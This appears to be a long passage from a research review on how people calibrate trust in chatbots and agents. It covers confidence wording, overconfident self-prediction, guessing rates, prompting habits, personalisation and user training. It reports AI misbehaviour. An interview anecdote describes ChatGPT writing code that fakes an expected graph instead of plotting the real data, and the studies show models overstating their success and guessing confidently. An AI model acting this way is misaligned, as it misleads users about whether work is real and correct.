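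The wording strongly affected participants' estimates, which were lowest for "not sure" answers and highest for "sure" ones with all three models. But the researchers had shown each question about equally often with each wording, so the wording didn't indicate whether an answer was right. To see the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, they kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" for a model confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

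| Model | People's calibration error, ordinary → matched | People's AUC, ordinary → matched | Share of discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 → 0.150 | 0.589 → 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 → 0.225 | 0.602 → 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 → 0.111 | 0.593 → 0.689 | 51% |

Three levels of wording thus closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUC was 0.649, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. On the other hand, no participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently honest. People who did might learn that its expressions of doubt are informative and pay more attention to them.

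The doubtful explanations also differed in content, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were not sure. In one case, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. A smaller experiment with 81 people avoided this problem by having GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their original explanations to sound more or less sure. Matched wording again raised people's AUC, to 0.678 and 0.689, so the improvement evidently did not depend on new reasons for doubt.

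Better judgements of the model did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not improve their accuracy, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right. Outside an experiment, an accurate "not sure" would help people avoid mistakes, because they can look the answer up or ask somebody.

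### Can a model predict whether it will succeed?

People also want to know whether a model can do a task before they assign it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately attempt them. On average, every model's estimates were too high. Most models' estimates still distinguished the tasks they solved from the ones they failed better than chance. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models from Anthropic did improve.

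The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They picked tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Each prompt included the earlier contracts and their results, so the model had evidence of its past failures.

A model breaks even whether it accepts every contract or declines them all. With perfect foresight, it would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. A model with modest foresight might solve 65% of the half it rates most promising. Accepting only that half would earn it 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or $0.15 per contract offered. But if it is so confident that it accepts every contract, its foresight earns it nothing.

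Roughly, the models that learned were those that began turning down more contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many and earned almost nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, mainly by turning down more work, though they hardly got better at telling one task from another. All the models still overestimated their chances at the end. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from the overestimates.

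In these two experiments, the researchers had to turn off thinking before the answer, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task before predicting whether it would. The results therefore don't show how well models predict their success with thinking on. The third experiment allowed thinking for some models. Ten models worked through 499 software problems that needed many steps, and after every step the researchers asked the model to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding.

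Most of the models did not get better at estimating whether they would succeed as they worked through a task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their estimates best distinguished the two fairly early in a task. Models that thought before answering did no better than the others.

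Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, after asking AI agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after their tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, even though the agents had less information, but not all of these differences were significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the prompt presented the review as a search for bugs. Someone checking a coding agent's program would therefore do better to ask the agent what is wrong with the code than whether it works.

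### Judging a performance afterwards

People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn more from doing a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted American football results and Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after. The lead researcher, Trent Cash, says people typically expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards guess 16. The chatbots didn't correct their estimates in this way and if anything became more confident.

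Google's Gemini was the most extreme case. It predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised an average of 0.93, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.4. ChatGPT-4 recognised 12.5, about as many as people did. The researchers collected their data over two years of model updates and found the overconfidence in more than one release, but all of these versions are now old.

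The football predictions show why a user should ask about discrimination as well as calibration. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) reports early results in which ChatGPT's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, while people were slightly underconfident. Yet neither ChatGPT nor the people could reliably tell which of their predictions were correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.05 and 0.24 in every group (1 would be perfect). A user could therefore estimate ChatGPT's overall accuracy from its average confidence, but its confidence was almost useless for choosing which prediction to bet on.

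Cash nevertheless recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is when the answer matters, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. Bayes' rule supports this advice even for an overconfident model. Doubt is stronger evidence of an error when the model rarely expresses it about right answers. Suppose a model expresses doubt about 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If a user starts out thinking an answer is 50% likely to be right, an expression of doubt should lower that to 20%, while a confident reply should hardly change it.

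Developers have access to better evidence than the model's statements. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used numbers from inside small open models, recorded while the models worked on programming tasks, to predict whether they would complete them. These predictions were consistently better than ones based on the generated text. If the same holds for large commercial models, a company could warn users of a likely failure even when the model's text contains no warning. Users can make this measurement themselves only if they run an open model and know how to examine its internal numbers.

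### How often do models guess?

A model can also indicate what it knows by declining to answer. "I don't know" is useful only if the model writes it when it lacks the answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do this.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports a *hallucination rate*. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. "Guessing rate" describes it better, since it measures what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. The test has 3,000 open questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the models cannot use search or other tools.

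Models may guess because of how tests are scored. On an ordinary exam, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so declining is better.

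The guessing rates below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), except for GPT-6.2 Astra's, which comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers. "Max" and "high" are different companies' labels, so they don't necessarily mean the same amount of thinking.

To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and always gives those correctly, and that it guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest. When it does answer, the chance that the answer is right is:

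$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{k}{k + (1-k)\,g}$$

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | Right if it knows 20% | Right if it knows 50% | Right if it knows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 30% | 63% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 86% | 96% | Over 99% |

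How far users can trust a fluent reply therefore depends on which model wrote it. On a topic where each model knows half the answers, a reply from GPT-6.2 Astra is right slightly more than half the time, while one from Gemini 4 Argon is nearly always right. The difference almost disappears on easy topics, where even a model that guesses freely knows most of the answers. It is largest on obscure topics, where users are also least able to notice a mistake.

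The models do not actually know equal shares of the answers. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score on the test, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for Gemini 4 Argon. It also gave about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Argon gave about two. When they answered, Opus 5.5 was right about 79% of the time and Argon about 96%. A user who can check every answer gets more from Opus 5.5, but one who can't is better off with Argon if a wrong answer does noticeably more harm than a right one does good.

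A low guessing rate does not indicate wide knowledge, since a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

The rate also depends on the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15%. After the company removed questions that had become too easy for leading models, the model's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. A user's own questions will differ from those in either version of the test, and a chatbot with search turned on may find answers it would otherwise have guessed.

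Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Neither figure can measure the same thing as Artificial Analysis' 51%. For instance, hallucinations will be a far lower percentage of all replies than of the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

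Guessing rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher, at 59%. A user who learned to trust or distrust one version's confident answers may have to relearn how far to trust them after an update.

Detecting a difference this large takes few questions. By the sample-size formula used for WordBot's hints, about eight per model are enough to tell a rate of 59% from one of 4%. The model must be unable to answer them, and questions about invented people or places are the easiest to write. But they make a lenient test, because a model may admit ignorance about an invented name and still guess about a real one, as ChatGPT did in Jacomy and Borra's exercise. Questions about obscure facts that the user can look up take more work to collect, but they are closer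 to the cases in which a guess does harm.

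## How do users' habits and beliefs change over days and months of ordinary use?

In laboratory studies with repeated rounds, researchers usually told participants how well the AI had done and then asked what they believed. In ordinary use, people often never learn whether an answer was right, and nobody asks what they believe. Chat logs record what users type over weeks or months, and interviews record what users remember and think, but the logs and interviews usually come from different people.

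### How quickly do prompting habits settle?

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 139,535 conversations that 7,955 users had with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of chats from a public chatbot page whose users had agreed to share them.

The researchers studied only the first prompt of each conversation. An earlier project had split these prompts into parts, including the *request*, which is what the user wants done, and the *expression*, which is the wording around it. In "Can you help me write a cover letter?", the request is to write a cover letter and the expression is "Can you help me". This split let the researchers check whether someone who moved from cover letters to computer code also changed how they asked.

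To compare two expressions, the researchers used a language model that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two texts depends on the angle θ between their vectors:

$$d = 1 - \cos\theta$$

Identical texts have a distance of 0. An expression counted as a new type if it was at least 0.125 away from every type the user had already tried. The researchers counted requests in the same way, and fitted a curve to the average number of types after *i* conversations:

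$$\text{requests} \approx 0.645\,i + 0.898 \qquad \text{expressions} \approx 1.004\,\ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450$$

These curves describe the 2,032 most active users, who had at least ten conversations over at least 15 days.

| Conversations so far | Types of request | Types of expression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People kept bringing new kinds of task, about two for every three conversations, but seldom found new ways to ask. They tried fewer new expressions as time went on, though Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate this when they conclude that habits settle within three to five conversations. By their own curve, more than a third of the expressions a user had tried by the 20th conversation came after the fifth. Consecutive prompts also grew more alike over time, and this trend nearly vanished when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's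 conversations.

Users did not settle on the same wording. The average distance between different users' expressions stayed at about 0.16, while the distance between one user's consecutive expressions was 0.08 to 0.11. The steady distance between users suggests that practice did not lead them all to the most effective way of asking.

### Do the first conversations shape the later ones?

Users who wrote "please" in their first five conversations wrote it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for the other users. Similar differences appeared for "can you", "help" and ten other words or phrases. For commas, which have little to do with how somebody sees the chatbot, the first group's rate was only 2.4 times the second's.

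Zhu and colleagues think that early prompts prime later ones, but polite people may just write "please" throughout. The researchers tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gave each user a personal baseline, and early use still strongly predicted later use. But whether someone wrote "please" in their first five conversations is also fixed for each person, so the model can't separate a habit formed in those conversations from one the person already had.

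It is also unclear why users whose first five expressions were more varied went on using the chatbot for longer, by about 6% for each extra 0.01 in average distance. Early experimenting may have shown them more uses for the chatbot, or people with many uses in mind may both vary their wording and stay longer. The researchers acknowledge that logs can't establish cause. An experiment could do so by showing new users either one example prompt or several very different ones and comparing their prompts a few months later.

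Users' habits also vary with the task. When people wanted emotional support or company, their wording differed from their usual style nearly twice as much as it did in randomly chosen groups of their conversations. For brainstorming and planning, it differed only about 10% more than in the random groups.

### What a narrow habit hides

A log can show that someone typed "summarise this" 40 times, but not why. The user may believe that wording makes no difference, may know better ways to ask but not think them worth the effort, or may never have considered the question. WildChat doesn't record whether users were satisfied, so someone who repeats a prompt may be doing so because it works or because they have given up on getting better results.

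The users' identities and prior experience are also uncertain. The researchers grouped conversations by anonymised internet address, so a family sharing a connection could look like one person. The records begin about five months after ChatGPT's release, so some people had surely used a chatbot before their first conversation on this page.

Still, a narrow habit limits the evidence users get. Someone who always asks for summaries in the same few words may decide that a mediocre summary is the best the model can do, when one more sentence of instruction would have produced a good one. Repeating the request 40 times won't correct that belief, because every result comes from the same wording. Unlike people in the abstention trap, who miss a model's improvement because they stopped giving it a task, these users keep giving the model tasks and still miss part of what it can do.

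How much users miss by keeping to one style of prompt depends on the task. For recalling facts from Wikipedia, Calderon and colleagues found that two styles of question worked equally well overall, so users may miss little there. They probably miss more when the prompt has to explain what they want, as in writing or programming. We can learn little from the logs about how people test a model's knowledge, because the dataset leaves out direct factual questions, such as who the prime minister of Canada is.

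### How people keep using a model they distrust

Interviews can reveal users' reasons, which logs don't record. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for an hour each between May and September 2025. Fifteen were not native speakers of English. All but one used language models, mostly ChatGPT.

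Viana and colleagues describe long-term use as a cycle. A failure draws the user's attention to a risk. The user finds a way to reduce it, and then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains. The next unfamiliar failure starts the cycle again.

| What participants described | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model making things up | 35 |
| Setting limits on what they use it for | 35 |
| Rewording prompts until the answer improves | 32 |
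| Checking answers outside the model | 31 |
| Giving up on it for particular tasks | 22 |
| Comparing answers from several models | 12 |

The interviewer asked directly about several of these subjects, including strange assumptions by the model and changes in trust, so the counts don't show how often people think about them unprompted.

One doctoral student's two-year account begins with ChatGPT writing nearly all the code for the student's statistical analyses. Later, the student spent two hours prompting ChatGPT about a data problem without success, then solved it in half an hour with documentation and video tutorials. Soon afterwards, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because ChatGPT had written a function that generated the expected result instead of plotting the real one. The student now tries documentation and programming forums first and ChatGPT last.

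The graph failure was unusually informative because its cause was visible in the code, and it showed that a program can run without errors and still be wrong. A false reference is also easy to recognise once somebody looks it up. Another participant stopped using language models to find research papers because weeding out the invented ones took as long as an ordinary search. Both users still found the model useful but came to believe it was unreliable for a particular task. Viana and colleagues did not test whether such beliefs were accurate. Somebody who gave up on finding papers after using a model without web search may now be avoiding a task that newer systems handle well.

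After leaving so much code to ChatGPT, the student had also forgotten how to set up a data frame, the basic table of the programming language R. Twenty of the 36 participants described losing some skill or mental sharpness. Users deciding whether to hand over a task compare the model with themselves, so losing skills can make them favour the model even when it stays the same.

### Do people hold two mental models at once?

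Twenty participants alternated between treating the model as a tool and treating it as something like a person. One called it a "mathematical framework" that couldn't be trusted, but also thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues conclude that users switch between mental models rather than refining a single one as they gain experience, and that this switching makes the system's failures easier to tolerate.

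The quotations support a weaker reading. The participant who thanked the model also knew that politeness might not improve the answers, so they had a stable belief about how the system works and a social habit that didn't depend on it. Similarly, people swear at printers without believing that printers have feelings. To show that users switch mental models, a researcher would have to find that their predictions change too, for example that they expect more loyalty or better judgement from the model while treating it as a person.

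### The work of staying in use

All this checking takes time. One participant compared answers from several models side by side. Others rewrote prompts, looked up sources, or reconsidered whether they should do each task themselves. A model saves time only if prompting, checking and fixing together are faster than the old way of working. Chatbot logs don't record most of this work because it happens in a library catalogue or in the user's head.

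People may also keep using a model for reasons other than trust. The study's title comes from a student who felt that competitors would gain an advantage by using AI. Seventeen participants cited demands from their university or field, and nine of the 15 non-native speakers said the tools made up for a disadvantage in English. Viana and colleagues go further, describing continued use as compliance under pressure. But 29 participants justified their use by its efficiency, and people can dislike a tool's faults and still find it worth using. Either way, long use is poor evidence that users are satisfied with the model or understand it. This also affects how to interpret the WildChat result on people who stayed longer.

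### What changed over five days of conversation?

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed people from day to day. These researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 participants talk to a language model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on five days in a row. They wanted to know what *personalisation* does, meaning that a system adapts its replies to information about the user. They randomly assigned people to three groups:

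- In the *control* group, the model had no information about the participant.
- In the *memory* group, its prompt included a summary of the participant's earlier conversations.
- In the *survey* group, its prompt included a summary of a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand.

Participants rated the model after each conversation, and the researchers counted the personal details they had shared.

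| Measure | Rise per day in the control group | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | 0.15 | None detected |
| Model's competence | 0.14 | None detected |
| Model's usefulness | 0.14 | None detected |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | Lower at first in both groups; rose faster in the survey group |
| Personal details shared | 0.16 | Rose faster in the memory group |

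Ratings of competence rose by a little over half a point from the first day to the last. Akbulut and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to repeated exposure. Their evidence about personalisation is stronger than their evidence about exposure, because they randomly assigned only personalisation. Everyone in the analysis had five conversations, and the topic changed each day, so ratings may have risen because later topics suited the model better. A group that discussed the fifth topic on its first day would have helped separate the two explanations.

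The rise in perceived competence shows a change in participants' attitudes, but not that they had learned what the model was good at. Relationship advice seldom has a correct answer to check, and the researchers did not ask participants to predict where the model would fail.

One set of questions, asked at the end, does come close to testing knowledge. Participants rated how well the model seemed to know them and how far it had adapted its replies. The memory and survey groups gave clearly higher ratings than the control group, by 0.8 and 0.9 points. So people noticed a real difference in the model's global behaviour, but this did not affect how competent they thought it was.

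Participants in the memory group increasingly shared more personal details than those in the control group. They did not describe their conversations as any more intimate, so researchers relying on a questionnaire instead of the log would have missed the difference.

The researchers also tested overreliance after the last conversation. Participants had to choose plausible new uses for a household object, and the model suggested some impossible ones. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. But the researchers didn't run this test on the first day, so the result can't show whether five days of conversation had made people less careful.

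### Agents: predicting actions as well as answers

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an AI agent can open files, send messages or change a program before its user has seen anything. The user therefore needs to know what the agent can access, and to predict what it will do and when it will stop and ask.

*HCAI Agentic Systems* points out that an agent is harder to understand when it breaks a task into many steps, sometimes shared among several agents. If a user can predict each step with 95% accuracy, and the steps are independent, the chance of predicting all 20 steps of a task correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Users can do without predicting every step, as long as they foresee the ones they can't undo.

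The programmer described by Sanchez and colleagues, who believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, has made an understandable mistake. Programmers often list files containing passwords there so that Git won't share them. But the list only affects Git, and an agent with permission to read the project folder may still be able to open those files. If it opens a settings file containing a password while debugging a failed database connection, the password becomes part of the prompt and goes to the company that runs the model.

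Experience may never correct this belief. The agent can fix the connection whether or not it has read the password, so a good result doesn't show which files it opened. Users can check a chatbot's answer, but here they have to check the agent's actions by looking at its permissions and its record of opened files.

The programmer can also test the belief safely by creating an empty test project, putting a made-up word in a listed file, and asking the agent what the file contains. The belief is false if the agent returns the word, but failure to return it is only weaker evidence that the belief is true, because the agent may be able to read the file and have declined to this time.

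### What do users know and want to know about agents?

For *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman, Kunde and colleagues studied 24 people at a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to search for information. According to the summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 participants described the chatbot in terms of search, and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. The chatbot did search, but describing it that way leaves out how it chooses its sources and which ones it uses in the answer.

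Many participants judged answers by simple signs such as length, and they were often confident in wrong answers. Sixteen wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of them opened the details provided. So some people who say they want an explanation won't click to open it, and those who do may not understand it.

People who have never used an agent also struggle with how much to ask for at once. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that some first-time users thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed prompts to keep the agent from doing the wrong thing. Users also misunderstood when and why they had to take over from the agent. They formed their beliefs mostly from what happened, because the interface gave few clear signs in advance.

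### Giving a long task to a colleague and to an AI

Experienced users have firmer expectations. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to plan a project that would take a new team member several months. Each participant had 20 minutes to describe it for a human colleague and another 20 to describe it for an AI. Because the project and the writer stay the same, the two descriptions can be compared directly.

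The descriptions for colleagues averaged 175 words, and those for the AI averaged 346. Participants gave colleagues a goal, reasons to care about it and open questions. They gave the AI tighter instructions, such as exact lists of what to produce, sources to use, and points at which to stop and report. The researchers compare the first approach to a compass and the second to "railway tracks". One participant worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a powerful one that needs constant upkeep, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler.

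Participants gave these instructions mainly because they thought an AI follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose, and that it pushes ahead when it should ask. One participant therefore required a daily report on what the AI had learned and whether its thinking had changed. This participant also gave the AI explicit permission to explore, which nobody thought a colleague needed. Some also wanted regular reports so that the AI would slow down enough for them to keep up.

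Distrust explains only part of the extra length. Participants also kept the human version short to save a colleague's time, whereas an AI can read any amount of background material. No AI carried out the projects, so the study shows what experienced users expected but not whether they were right. They were thinking of models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since surpassed.

Detailed instructions can also keep users from revising an old belief. If the agent succeeds, the user may credit the instructions, but can't tell from that success whether a short description would have worked as well. Long tasks make this harder to find out because each attempt may take hours or days. Someone who learns from ten quick prompts in an afternoon might see only a few finished projects in a month. The easiest test is to repeat a small completed task with a much shorter description and compare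 the results.

### What happens to beliefs when the model changes?

The WildChat page offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added GPT-4 in October 2023. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three conversations with each model. These people's expressions were very similar to one another in their last few conversations with GPT-3.5. Their first few expressions with GPT-4 differed from those much more, typically by a distance of 0.1 to 0.2.

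Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. But they compared the new prompts only with the old ones, not with other new ones. A person who dropped one fixed phrase and immediately adopted another would produce the same result without exploring. The safer conclusion is that people changed their wording when they moved to a new model. They had chosen to move, so they knew that something was different. An unannounced update might not have the same effect.

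Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make a human-AI team perform worse. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), performance can recover as users adjust their beliefs to the new version. Recovery may take longer when users can't tell what an update has changed, a problem the paper calls *update opacity*. Some users may also defer to the new version just because it is newer.

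*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse, and another in which merely announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. Users can regain trust without forming a more accurate mental model, because an announcement without details gives them a reason to forgive past mistakes but doesn't show them which of their beliefs are out of date.

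People notice some changes at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and abruptly withdrew GPT-4o, many users objected, although OpenAI had presented the new model as better and less likely to flatter. Zhu and colleagues recount that some users found their usual prompts no longer worked as well, and others missed GPT-4o's warmer style or felt they had lost a companion.

Every reply has a tone, so users can notice a change in tone within minutes. A change in accuracy is much harder to notice, because a user would have to check hundreds of answers from each version to tell a 2% error rate from a 5% one. After an update, people may therefore revise their beliefs about a model's tone immediately but keep their old beliefs about its knowledge for months. Researchers could test this by asking the same users to predict a model's answers shortly before an update and again in the weeks after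 it, and telling only half of them that the model had changed.

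## Does teaching users a model's weaknesses improve how they use it?

People rarely learn from ordinary use where a model is unreliable, but a developer can test the model on thousands of questions, find out which kinds it often gets wrong, and tell users. Such a warning helps only if users recognise the tasks it applies to and have a better option for those tasks than following the model.

### Lessons about how a system works

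In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people AuPair, a music recommender that worked like an internet radio station. Users named an artist, and AuPair played songs by similar artists. Users could then steer it by rating songs or giving instructions, such as never to play anything from the 1980s. Only one participant knew any computer science.

All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty, chosen at random, were taught for another 15 minutes how AuPair worked, including how it determined that two artists were similar. Everyone then used it on their own for five days.

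Before and after those five days, they answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. The researchers scored the answers as follows:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i\,c_i$$

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the participant's confidence from 1 to 4. Scores could range from −24 to 24, and a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one.

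People who had the extra lesson scored higher on both days. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two days, so five days of use did not make up for the missing lesson. But the people who missed the lesson became more confident that they understood AuPair. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the other group's 5.3.

Better understanding did not clearly lead to more satisfying playlists. The two groups were about equally satisfied, and people with higher final scores were not significantly more satisfied. Kulesza and colleagues give more weight to the finding that people whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to think their effort had been worthwhile. However, improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in those ratings. Good results could also have caused the improvement, since someone whose station responds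 well to instructions has more chance to learn how it works.

Lessons about chatbots have had mixed results. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students either to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not reduce that share, and students who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions. Someone who learns only that ChatGPT makes mistakes still can't tell which suggestions are wrong, and may end up doubting correct ones.

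A longer lesson with practice worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and pupils practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

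| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The pupils' behaviour changed more than their scores. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups, rather than individual pupils, so these may have differed in scientific ability. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, the follow-up questions are encouraging, because a pupil who asks one has noticed that the answer might not be good enough. Pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI did not predict how they behaved.

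### Warnings about particular kinds of task

General lessons don't tell users which tasks a particular system does badly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested more specific warnings, which they call *behaviour descriptions*. Each describes how an AI performs on one kind of case, such as confusing two particular birds 80% of the time.

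Researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks and scripted an AI's answers so that it did badly on two groups of cases in each task. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the descriptions.

| Task | AI right on 40% | AI right on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
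| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker |

Each person saw five cases from each of the two groups and 20 other cases, on which the AI was 95% accurate. A description appeared on the screen whenever it applied. Like the transcripts in the speech translation game, the descriptions were provided during the task, so the experiment doesn't show what people would remember without them.

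People who had both the AI's answers and the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. They did not do significantly better on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. But overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the descriptions than with the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks. This last comparison matters most for judging whether the descriptions helped, though with about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

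Woodpeckers were the only case where the descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI. People could tell the two kinds of woodpecker apart without the AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and recovered when they also saw the warning. The warnings made no significant difference in the other groups of cases. Instead, people with descriptions seemed to follow the AI more on cases that had no warning.

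The reviews show that a warning can be hard to act on. If an AI is right only 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, compared with 22 for always following it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Wording such as "this answer is probably wrong, so choose the other one" might have helped more than a percentage.

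Following the AI more on the remaining cases was sensible here, because it was nearly always right about them. Doing so would be riskier with a real system whose developers had found only some of its weaknesses, because a user who sees warnings on some answers may assume that answers without warnings are safe. People rated the AI's helpfulness and their trust in it about the same with and without descriptions, so a questionnaire would not have revealed any change in how much they relied on it.

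### Finding the weaknesses automatically

Cabrera and colleagues chose the AI's weaknesses themselves. With a real model, somebody has to find them first, and may have to do so again after every update. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method that does most of this automatically. It has four stages:

1. *Collecting choices.* People do a task with and without an AI, and the researchers record their answers and when they use the AI's.
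2. *Finding groups.* A program turns each example into a vector and searches for groups of similar examples where people would do better by changing their habits, whether by using the AI more or by using it less.
3. *Describing the groups.* A language model writes a short description of each group. The program then looks for an example outside the group that fits the description well and one inside that fits it badly, and the model uses them to improve the description.
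4. *Teaching.* For each group, the user tries an example with the AI's help and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description, along with advice to use or ignore the AI on such cases.

The program scores a rule by how many mistakes it would prevent. Suppose people following their usual habits make 30 mistakes on a group of 100 questions, but would make 18 if they always used the AI's answer. The rule "use the AI for these" then has a gain of 12. The program keeps a group only if the gain is large enough.

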